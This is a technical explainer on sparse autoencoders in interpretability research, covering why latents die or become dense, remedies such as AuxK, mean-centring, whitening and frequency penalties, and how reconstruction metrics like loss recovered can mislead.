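Gao and colleagues combined the matched starting weights with AuxK, a relative of ghost gradients that is cheaper and keeps the SAE's normal activation function. Once a latent has been silent for 10 million tokens, training flags it as dead. For each input, the SAE selects the 512 highest-scoring dead latents and uses them to predict the error that the live latents left:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 512 dead}} f_i\,d_i, \qquad L_{total} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2$$

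The weight α is typically 1/32. The auxiliary term selects only among dead latents, so a dead latent can be selected and get a gradient. That gradient also turns the latent's direction towards something the SAE currently misses. The auxiliary term adds only about 10% to the computation, because the second pass reuses the scores from the first, and computing those scores takes up most of a pass.

In tests on GPT-2 small, most of the reduction in dead latents came from AuxK and the matched initialization together. The number of dead latents rose early in training and then fell. The same two remedies kept the share of dead latents to 7% in the 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4's activations.

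AuxK can have a large effect on the number of dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings for medical search and counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of the training documents or queries. For embeddings from a Gemini model and an SAE with 9,216 latents, AuxK changed the number of dead latents as follows, averaged over three random seeds.

| k | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
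|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2%) |

The number of dead latents with AuxK varied a lot between seeds. At k = 64 the 95% confidence interval was ±116, three times the average, but the reduction from AuxK was still many times larger than this uncertainty. Without AuxK, doubling k halved the number of dead latents, as expected if many of them were dead because their activations did not rank among the top k.

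AuxK also needs enough training data. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied it to TopK SAEs on a weather-forecasting network and found that SAEs with low k took much longer to clear their dead latents, especially with large dictionaries, and that some of the sparsest never cleared them. Training used each data point only once, so these SAEs could not train for longer on the same data.

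### A small push for silent latents

Anthropic took a different approach in its January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU SAEs. Instead of asking dead latents to predict the error, it applies a small penalty to every latent that doesn't fire, whether or not it counts as dead:

$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The penalty grows with the distance between a latent's score and its threshold, so it pulls the two together. (The published formula has the latent's value f_i in place of π_i. The name "pre-act loss" suggests the score, and with f_i the term could not raise the score of a latent far below its threshold.)

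The weight λ_P is only 0.000003, compared with 10 to 20 for the sparsity term, because latents are inactive nearly all the time. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, the loss pushes it up on 9,999 tokens for each one on which the sparsity term can push it down. A large λ_P would make latents fire on too many tokens. Anthropic found the loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents, but published no comparison with and without it.

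The same recipe uses a sample of the data to set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/M of inputs, where M is the number of latents. With a million latents, each starts by firing on 1% of inputs, and about 10,000 fire on each input. The slowly rising sparsity weight then reduces this number. Anthropic thought this initialisation was important for avoiding dead latents. One likely reason is that every latent starts with inputs to learn from, even if its scores would otherwise be negative on all of them.

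### The same SAE can lose 0% or 72%

The share of dead latents can differ greatly between the models studied, even in the same set-up, whereas every remedy so far treats death as a fault in training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same architecture, settings and auxiliary losses on several models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The share also varied within ESM3, a protein language model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

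Their explanation starts from the average activation vector μ. Suppose that the biases are zero, as they are at the start of training in many recipes. A latent's score then splits into two parts, where w_i is its encoder row:

$$\pi_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

In some models, a few coordinates of the activation vector are large and nearly constant across all tokens. These coordinates shift a latent's score by nearly the same amount on every input, while the other coordinates make the score vary with the input's content. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the constant coordinate adds about 10 to the latent's score on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10. The other coordinates can rarely offset a shift that large, so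 the latent fires on almost every input or almost none.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem by outlier severity, which compares the length of the mean with the length of the vector of standard deviations:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

### Predicting the number born dead

At the start of training, encoder rows point in random directions, so the shifts of different latents follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. Each latent's signal varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√n. The shifts are therefore spread γ times as widely as the signals, regardless of n.

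Take γ = 8, and choose units in which the signals have a standard deviation of 1 and the shifts a standard deviation of 8. Simon and colleagues call a latent dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out inputs. Among that many draws from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about C = 4.26. A latent with a shift below −4.26 will therefore never have a positive score. The share of latents with such a shift is

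$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right) = \Phi(-0.53) \approx 30\%$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

In a TopK SAE a positive score is not enough, because the latent also has to rank among the k highest. At high γ, the signals are too small to change the ranking much, so nearly the same latents win on every input. With k = 64 and M = 8,192 latents, the bar is the shift that only 64 latents exceed, which is t_k = 2.42 standard deviations above zero, or 19.4 in these units. A latent whose largest signal is 4.26 needs a shift of at least 15.1 to reach it. The share that falls short is

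$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right) = \Phi(1.89) \approx 97\%, \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right)$$

This 97% includes the 30% whose scores are always negative, so only about 240 of the 8,192 latents would ever fire. The next table gives the same calculation for other values of γ.

| γ | Always negative | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
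|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 16 | 40% | 98% |
| 32 | 45% | 99% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The limit for always-negative scores is 50% because a random row is equally likely to point with the mean or against it. The TopK formula assumes that the bar is the same for every input, which is a good approximation only when γ is above about 3.

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of latents dead at initialisation in 454 combinations of model and layer, across language, vision, protein and genomic models. With no fitted parameters, the rank correlation was 0.82 for always-negative latents and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k. Rank correlation measures only whether the order is right, but the predicted shares were also usually close, though sometimes too high. For ESM3, whose main test layer has a γ of about 8, the formula predicts that 97% of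 latents are dead at initialisation, but the measured share was 83%.

Heavy tails explain much of the excess. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some inputs activated latents that the formula counted as dead. For such layers, the formula is therefore best read as an upper bound on how many latents are always negative.

The correlation also depends on how γ is measured. Before computing it, Simon and colleagues rescale every token's activation vector to the same length. Without this step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a vision model, was −0.61. The rescaling is reasonable because large differences in length between tokens inflate σ but don't change which latents rank highest on any token.

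### Two ways back to life

A latent can recover in two ways, depending on why it is dead. Simon and colleagues separated the two ways using artificial data with 50 dimensions and 100 known features, which let them set γ directly.

Outranked latents have positive scores but do not reach the top k. They recover quickly because the latents that outrank them change. Early in training, the latents that point along the mean fire on every input and grow to reconstruct it. Once they reconstruct the mean, their values fall, so the score needed to enter the top k drops and other latents get in. At γ = 20, recovery took about 200,000 steps, and about as long with the decoder bias frozen or with AuxK on.

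Whether always-negative latents recover depends on the decoder bias, which the SAE subtracts from the input before encoding. As the bias learns the input mean, the shift caused by that mean disappears and the latents' scores rise towards zero. These latents stayed dead for the whole run when the bias was frozen, but recovered slowly when it could learn, and some were still dead after 2 million steps.

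The bias learns the mean slowly, partly because its gradient is not multiplied by the input. An encoder weight's gradient is, so when the mean is large, a small change in the weights has a large effect. The latents therefore learn the mean first, and once they reconstruct it, little error remains to move the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights so that only the bias could learn, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training it was at about 87% after a million.

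The time needed depends on the length of the mean as well as on γ. One layer of ESM3 and one of AlphaFold3 both had a γ of about 15 and began with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean was 160 times as long. After the same amount of training, ESM3 was down to 83% and AlphaFold3 was still at 98%. (The 72% for AlphaFold3 above comes from a separate result.)

The fast route can also kill latents, because some live ones drop below zero while the bar is falling and join the always-negative group. At γ = 8, this barely happened. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled half of the recovery, and at γ = 30 they cancelled all of it. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, the share of outranked latents fell by 79 percentage points but the share of always-negative latents rose by 76, so the total share of dead latents barely changed.

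### Why AuxK stops helping

AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents' scores, so a latent with a negative score gets no gradient from it. The bias learned at the same rate with and without AuxK, although Simon and colleagues had expected AuxK to speed up that learning and so help these latents indirectly. AuxK did give a gradient to latents whose scores were positive but too low to be selected. This kept their scores above zero while the score needed for selection fell, so they did not become always negative.

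The benefit of AuxK therefore depends on γ. When γ was between about 5 and 20, most of the lasting deaths in the toy data happened during the fall, and AuxK prevented nearly all of them. When γ was 30 or higher, most of the always-negative latents were already dead at the start of training, and the fall was also too steep for AuxK to stop. In the worst cases among the real models, at least 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK. The near-complete recovery on Gemini embeddings suggests that few of those SAEs' dead latents were stuck below zero from the start.

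Ghost gradients can reach latents with negative scores because they use an exponential, which is never zero, but they did not fix deaths caused by the mean either. Simon and colleagues suspect that the signal is too small when scores are very negative. The rescaling in Anthropic's method would make up for a shift that all dead latents share, but not for differences between them, so a latent with a score of −10 still gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one with a score of −2.

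### Subtracting the mean

If the mean causes the deaths, subtracting it before training should prevent them. A simple way to do this is to start the decoder bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. The shift is then zero for every latent, and this adds no computation when the SAE runs.

Mean-centring without an auxiliary loss cut the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In a longer training run on layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end without any remedy and about 25% with AuxK. With centring, the share stayed near zero throughout. Simon and colleagues also found the surviving latents more useful, judging by how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that identified them well (an F1 score above 0.7) in SAEs with k = 16.

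| Dictionary size | Concepts found, no centring | Concepts found, with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred dictionary found more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. This is stronger evidence that centring helps than the count of live latents, because a latent can be alive without being useful.

The gain is much smaller for language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their suite, and centring changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low. Even GPT-2 had a layer in which 33% of latents were dead at initialisation, but training can revive such latents when γ is low. So γ probably doesn't explain the 90% dead latents that Gao and colleagues saw on GPT-2 small, especially since their recipe already started the decoder bias at the centre of the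 data. Their dictionary was about 250 times as large as Simon and colleagues', so far more latents competed for the same 32 places.

The choice of centre matters because, in a few models, a small number of tokens have extremely long activation vectors that pull the mean away from the typical token. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points, is much less sensitive to these tokens. The table gives the share of latents dead at initialisation on the layers where the choice mattered most.

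| Model | No centring | Ordinary mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (text) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (text) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues started the decoder bias at the geometric median, and Gao and colleagues later did the same. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe started it at zero. A later Anthropic rule sets each latent's encoder bias based on that latent's own scores, which has a similar effect to centring. For example, if a latent's scores are shifted by −10, its bias cancels the shift.

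Centring also helped JumpReLU SAEs on models with moderate γ. On DINOv2-L, for example, it cut the share of dead latents from 62.8% to zero. On AlphaFold3 and on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, the share fell to zero only because L0 rose above 640, ten times the target. An SAE that activates hundreds of latents per input has few dead ones, so the number of dead latents is hard to interpret without the L0.

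### When a few directions hold all the variance

Evo1 is also the exception among TopK SAEs. Centring reduced its share of dead latents at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, but 4 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most) account for 99% of the variance. Latents that point along these components have much larger signals than other latents, so they fill most of the top k places. Subtracting the mean does not correct this imbalance. The problem was milder in early layers of four other models, where 21% to 26% of latents were dead at initialisation after centring.

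PCA whitening removes the imbalance by rotating the activations so that each coordinate is one principal component, then rescaling each coordinate to the same variance. Every random encoder row then gets a signal of about the same size. Simon and colleagues found no dead latents at initialisation after whitening on any model they tested. On Evo1, the dead latents disappeared at about 60% of full whitening (on a log scale of variance). Rescaling the original coordinates to equal variance without rotating them only reduced the share of dead latents from 73% to 49%, because the coordinates were still correlated.

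A drawback of whitening is that it changes what the SAE is trained to reconstruct. If one direction has 1,000 times the variance of another, ordinary squared error gives it far more weight, but after whitening both count equally. Simon and colleagues cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt that found better features after whitening, but they warn that high-variance directions may hold more of the structure worth finding.

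Active Subspace Initialization projects the starting encoder and decoder weights onto the data's top principal components, so all latents start in directions where the data varies. It leaves the data and the loss unchanged. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, after finding that the outputs of attention blocks also concentrate their variance in relatively few directions. The method suits attention outputs, which in the models they studied still varied along the equivalent of 1,000 to 2,400 directions. The worst layers in Simon and colleagues' suite had the equivalent of only 3 to 31, and in those layers the default setting of 768 components didn't meaningfully reduce the number of dead latents. On Evo1, only settings of 1 or 2 components did, but these start every latent on a single line or plane, which defeats the purpose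 of a large dictionary.

Simon and colleagues suggest choosing between centring and whitening by measuring the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. They recommend whitening when it is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This threshold is more a warning sign than a rule, because in their own results three of the eight models whose worst layer fell below it had almost no dead latents after centring alone (2.3%, 0.5% and none). It is safer to run the test of dead latents at initialisation, which needs no training.

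### Deaths that start during training

Latents that are alive at the start of training can still die. Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU SAE that began with no dead latents, but about 80% of them died under the strongest L1 penalty. Ghost gradients helped somewhat with these deaths. High learning rates also caused latents to die, since a large update can push a latent below zero on every input.

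The optimiser can also kill a latent again just after it revives. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and uses them to set the size of the next update. When a latent has been inactive for many steps, these averages are out of date, and its first new gradient can cause an update large enough to switch it off permanently. Wang and colleagues substantially reduced such deaths with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a latent's averages only when the latent has a gradient. SparseAdam and centring address separate causes of death, so an SAE may need both.

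## Why do some latents fire on a large share of all tokens?

Some latents fire too often. Researchers usually call a latent dense, or high-frequency, if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. A latent that fires on a third of all tokens is unlikely to represent anything as specific as legal language, and people often find no pattern in the tokens that activate it. A large mean activation can make a latent fire on nearly every input, but most dense latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, so they need a different explanation.

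### Firing frequencies

To find dense latents, researchers run an SAE on a large sample of text, record the share of tokens on which each latent fires, and plot a histogram of these frequencies on a log scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used about 10 million tokens for each SAE of roughly 131,000 latents in their JumpReLU paper. With that many latents and an L0 of 75, the average latent fires on 0.057% of tokens. A latent at the 10% cut-off fires about 175 times as often, so it sits far into the right tail of the histogram.

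L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so it can't show whether some latents are dense. For example, two SAEs with 1,000 latents each can both have an L0 of about 10. In SAE A, every latent fires on 1% of tokens. In SAE B, ten latents fire on 50% of tokens and the other 990 on about 0.5%. Only 1% of B's latents are dense, but they account for about half of the active latents on an average token.

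### What firing costs a latent

Suppose a latent fires on a share ω of tokens. Its average cost per token depends on the sparsity rule.

| Rule | Cost of firing |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λ × ω × the latent's average value when active |
| L0 penalty | λ × ω |
| TopK | One of the k places, on a share ω of tokens |

None of these rules penalizes each firing more heavily as a latent fires more often. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues attributed dense latents to this property of the L0 penalty in research notes that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in 2025. SAE A and SAE B have the same L0 penalty, so if B's ten dense latents help with reconstruction, the penalty does not push training to remove them. The argument also applies to TopK, which fixes the total number of active latents but not how the firings are divided among them.

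The L1 penalty discourages latents with large values. For an isolated feature of strength 2, an L1 penalty with λ = 1 and an L0 penalty with λ = 0.25 have the same cut-off of 0.5, but each time the latent fires, the penalty is 1.5 under L1 and only 0.25 under L0. A latent representing a direction along which activations vary widely on most tokens would therefore incur a large L1 penalty. Gated SAEs apply an L1 penalty to their gate scores, which may be why they have fewer very dense latents. Training JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty would test this directly.

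TopK may further encourage dense latents. When a token needs fewer than k latents, a dense latent can take a spare place with almost no effect on reconstruction, because the latent it displaces would have contributed little.

### How common are they?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B after layers 9, 20 and 31. At the same delta loss, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. At a cut-off of 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when delta loss was low. This may be partly because Gated SAEs needed a higher L0, meaning more active latents per token, to reach the same delta loss. At both cut-offs, JumpReLU SAEs had as many dense latents as TopK SAEs or fewer.

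In each of these SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of latents (at most 78) fired on more than 10% of tokens. They still matter to anyone reading the SAE's output, because 75 latents that each fired on 10% of tokens would supply an average of 7.5 active latents per token. The share of these dense latents fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs.

Anthropic's June 2024 comparison shows how much the count depends on the cut-off and on L0.

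| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| ReLU with L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic concluded that both TopK and Gated SAEs had more dense latents than the standard design. The Gated SAE did have more latents that fire on over 0.1% of tokens, but not more that fire on over 1%.

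JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, and dense latents may have contributed to that advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a different loss could remove dense latents from JumpReLU SAEs, but conjectured that this might move the sparsity-fidelity curve back towards the Gated SAE curve. Gated SAEs could already be close to the best curve that SAEs without dense latents can reach.

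### Evidence that they are artefacts

The main evidence against dense latents is that people and language models struggle to explain them. In an SAE with k = 100, Anthropic found dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most seemed uninterpretable. Some of its SAEs with higher k also had several latents that fired on 20% to 50% of tokens for no clear reason. At k = 20, the densest latents were not a concern, so Anthropic recommended training sparser SAEs.

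Smith and colleagues found that interpretability scores fell as firing frequency rose, at every sparsity level they tested. But a low score does not prove that a latent is an artefact, because the latent could represent a signal that the model uses but that is hard to describe in words.

### Evidence that they are real signals

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, and identified the subspace spanned by the dense latents. When they removed this subspace from the activations and trained new SAEs on the remainder, the new SAEs had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

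Longer training did not help either, since the number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 steps. The experiment shows that dense latents come from particular directions in the activations, but not that those directions are meaningful, since removing a few directions with unusually high variance could have the same effect.

### Why they come in pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score:

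$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\ \cos\big(w_i, w_j\big)\cdot\cos\big(d_i, d_j\big)$$

The score for two latents is the cosine similarity of their encoder rows w multiplied by that of their decoder directions d. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two near-identical latents would also score highly, but the paper found none. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

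Pairs of opposite latents make sense because latent activations cannot be negative. Suppose a model stores a quantity as a number between −2 and 2 along one direction. One latent can represent only the positive values, so the SAE needs a second latent, pointing the opposite way, for the negative ones. If positive and negative values are equally common, each latent fires on up to half of all tokens, and the pair uses one active latent per token.

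*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) supports this account by showing mathematically that the optimal SAE uses two opposite latents for a dense variable but only one for a variable that is inactive more than half the time. This also explains why dense latents rarely fire on more than 50% of tokens. A signed activation function such as AbsTopK, which ranks scores by absolute value, needs only one latent for both halves of a dense variable. That latent could fire on nearly every token, so counts of dense latents are not comparable between signed and unsigned designs.

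The two sides of an opposite pair need not have opposite meanings. In a blinded audit on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* found that a judge could rarely name opposite meanings for them, whether the sides were two near-opposite latents in a Gated SAE or the positive and negative activations of a single latent.

### Stable subspace, unstable latents

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned dense latents that spanned the same subspace but differed individually. The sparsity rules can explain this. If two features are present on every token, two latents along the true directions can reconstruct them, but so can two latents along many other pairs of directions in the same plane, and two latents are active either way. When features are rare and occur separately,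 only the true directions let the SAE use one latent at a time. Several sets of directions also work equally well for the partly aligned latents that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found along the activations' main axis of variation.

A dense subspace can therefore be real even if each latent in it is an arbitrary mixture. This would explain why the latents are hard to interpret. It also means neither a low interpretability score nor the retraining experiment alone settles the dispute.

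### What do dense latents represent?

Sun and colleagues also looked for meanings in the dense latents of JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
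| Context-binding | The topic or entity currently under discussion | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token prediction | Last few layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
| Principal component | The activations' main axis of variation | Throughout |

Some of these latents fire often because they track common properties of text. For example, one alphabet latent, which promotes next tokens that begin with T, fires on 16% of tokens. But only 21 of the 114 alphabet latents at layer 25 fired on more than 10% of tokens, the cut-off for counting as dense.

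Nullspace latents made up 40% of all dense latents at layer 25. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along the directions of some of these latents, the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) changed much more than for randomly chosen latents. The effect shrank when they froze the scaling factor of the model's final normalisation step, which suggests that the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

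Context-binding latents are harder to fit into the usual picture of an SAE because a fixed label would not describe them well. One pair in layer 12 separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These directions may act as slots for whatever topic is active, although the experiment does not rule out an abstract meaning that stays the same.

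The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would make those latents artefacts.

Anthropic moved towards the same view in April 2025, after examining the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of copying activations. It found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, including content words, newlines and commas. It suspected that all ten had some interpretable role, because it had expected a dictionary of 30 million latents to split dense latents into sparser ones. It found no opposite pairs among them, but a transcoder solves a different problem from an SAE, and there is no obvious reason for it to learn such pairs.

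### Penalising frequency directly

A JumpReLU SAE can use almost any penalty built from step functions, including one that depends on how often each latent fires. Smith and colleagues replaced the L0 penalty with

$$\lambda\sum_i \omega_i\left(1+\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

where ω_i is the share of the training batch on which latent i fires and ω₀ is a constant. Latents that fire much less often than ω₀ pay almost the ordinary L0 price. With ω₀ = 0.1, each firing costs 1.01λ for a latent at 0.1%, 2λ for one at 10% and 6λ for one at 50%. SAE A's penalty rises only from 10λ to 11λ, while SAE B's rises from 10λ to about 35λ.

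The penalty also raises the thresholds of dense latents. Under L0, a threshold settles where a barely active latent improves reconstruction by λ. With this penalty, the required improvement is λ(1 + 2ω/ω₀), which is 11λ for a latent that fires on half of all tokens. The linear term keeps rare latents close to their usual frequencies. Penalising only the squared frequencies would put almost no penalty on rare firings, so the histogram would lose its low end as well as its high end.

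Smith and colleagues tested the penalty with ω₀ set to 0.1 and 0.01, on SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. It largely removed dense latents and, especially at ω₀ = 0.1, barely changed the rest of the histogram. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the L0 penalty but still compared favourably with Gated and TopK SAEs. Contrary to the 2024 conjecture, JumpReLU kept its lead at this one site after dense latents were largely removed.

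To judge interpretability, they weighted each latent's score by its firing frequency, because a few dense latents barely affect an ordinary average. If SAE B's ten dense latents scored 0 and all the others scored 0.8, the ordinary average would be 0.79 but the weighted one only 0.4. The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern between designs. On the weighted measure, the new penalty usually beat the L0 penalty, while Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. Scores for most designs fell as L0 rose, but scores for the new penalty eventually improved, and the team could not explain why.

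The new penalty may only split dense latents into less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. Replacing a latent that fires on 50% of tokens with ten that each fire on 5% leaves the L0 penalty unchanged but, with ω₀ = 0.1, cuts the new penalty from 3λ to 0.75λ. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility, and did not test the SAEs on tasks such as steering. A reader objected that dense latents might be the axes of a multi-dimensional feature, in which case splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's own features even if interpretability scores rose. The team agreed that this was plausible and presented the method as a proof of concept.

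Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the penalty in its next public release of SAEs, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). It added a frequency term to a main penalty that targets a chosen L0. An aggressive setting removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The paper doesn't separately report how much this worsened reconstruction. It reports that more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable in SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller difference than early descriptions of dense latents suggested.

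Sun and colleagues argue against such penalties because the penalties remove latents that track real signals. They suggest that SAEs could instead reserve part of their capacity for dense subspaces, so that these signals need not fit a sparsity rule designed for rare features.

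## How can two autoencoders be compared fairly?

Most claims that one activation function beats another are based on a plot of reconstruction quality against L0. Dictionary width, the amount of training, data scaling and the choice of measure also shift the curves, so a gap between two curves may not come from the activation functions.

### The four measures

Let CE_orig be the language model's average loss when it predicts the next token, CE_SAE its loss when the SAE's copy replaces the activation, and CE_zero its loss when a vector of zeros replaces it. With x̄ as the mean activation, the usual measures are

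$$L_0=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0,\qquad \text{normalised error}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

$$\text{delta loss}=CE_{SAE}-CE_{orig},\qquad \text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{CE_{SAE}-CE_{orig}}{CE_{zero}-CE_{orig}}$$

L0 counts an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 10, which puts ReLU SAEs at a disadvantage because they have many faint activations. It also ignores dictionary size, so fifty active latents out of a million count the same as fifty out of a thousand.

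Normalised error weights each direction by its variance, whether or not the language model uses that direction. The denominator also matters, because dividing by the mean squared length of the activations would make layers with large outliers look easy to reconstruct. At an outlier severity of 8, the mean accounts for 64/65 of the squared length, so an SAE that always output the mean would have an error of only 1.5%.

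Delta loss measures the SAE's effect on the model's predictions, but it is an average over tokens. An SAE that raised the loss by 1 on half the tokens and lowered it by 1 on the other half would have a delta loss of zero. Gao and colleagues also report the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities with and without the SAE, which is never negative, so changes on different tokens cannot cancel.

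Loss recovered turns delta loss into a percentage. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0, zeroing the activation raises it to 12.0, and substituting the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.3. Delta loss is then 0.3, and loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/10, or 97%.

### Why loss recovered flatters an SAE

Even with a score of 97%, a rise of 0.3 in the loss means that the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about a quarter (in the geometric mean). The score is high because zeroing raises the loss so much. A model that gave equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so a loss of 12.0 is worse than uniform guessing. An SAE with a loss of 3.0 in this example would still score 90%.

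Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They consider this compute equivalent the more natural measure. Calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute across a family of models, and few groups outside the large laboratories have that information.

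The percentage is also hard to compare between sites, because zeroing some sites raises the loss far more than zeroing others. The table shows four Gated SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B, all with an L0 of about 30. The model's original loss was 2.543.

| Site | Loss when zeroed | L0 | Loss with SAE | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 13 | 2.557 | 28 | 2.548 | 0.005 | 63.8% |
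| MLP output, layer 20 | 2.688 | 33 | 2.558 | 0.016 | 89.2% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 26.111 | 27 | 3.375 | 0.832 | 96.5% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.359 | 32 | 2.648 | 0.106 | 99.6% |

The attention SAE has the lowest percentage but increases the loss least. At that site the original loss and the zeroed loss differ by only 0.014, so tiny differences change the score a lot. A sparser Gated SAE there, with an L0 of 13, scored 76.6%.

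Loss recovered can exceed 100%. At the attention output of layer 27, a ReLU SAE with an L0 that rounds to zero recovered 121% of the loss. It did little more than output a constant, which gave better predictions than the real activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to the text they used, which differed from Gemma's pretraining data.

Delta loss avoids the arbitrary zero baseline, but its values aren't comparable across sites either. An attention block in the middle of a large model affects the loss so little that almost any replacement for its output gives a low delta loss. Comparisons are safest when both designs are tested at the same site on the same text.

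Good fidelity scores also don't show that training found good directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for SAEs whose decoder vectors could move only slightly from random starting points. These SAEs came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on next-token loss and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them.

### Building the curve

To draw a sparsity-fidelity curve, researchers fix the design and dictionary size and train several SAEs with different values of λ or k. They measure each SAE's L0 and reconstruction quality on held-out text and plot one point per SAE. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured reconstruction quality mainly by delta loss and secondarily by normalised error, using 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

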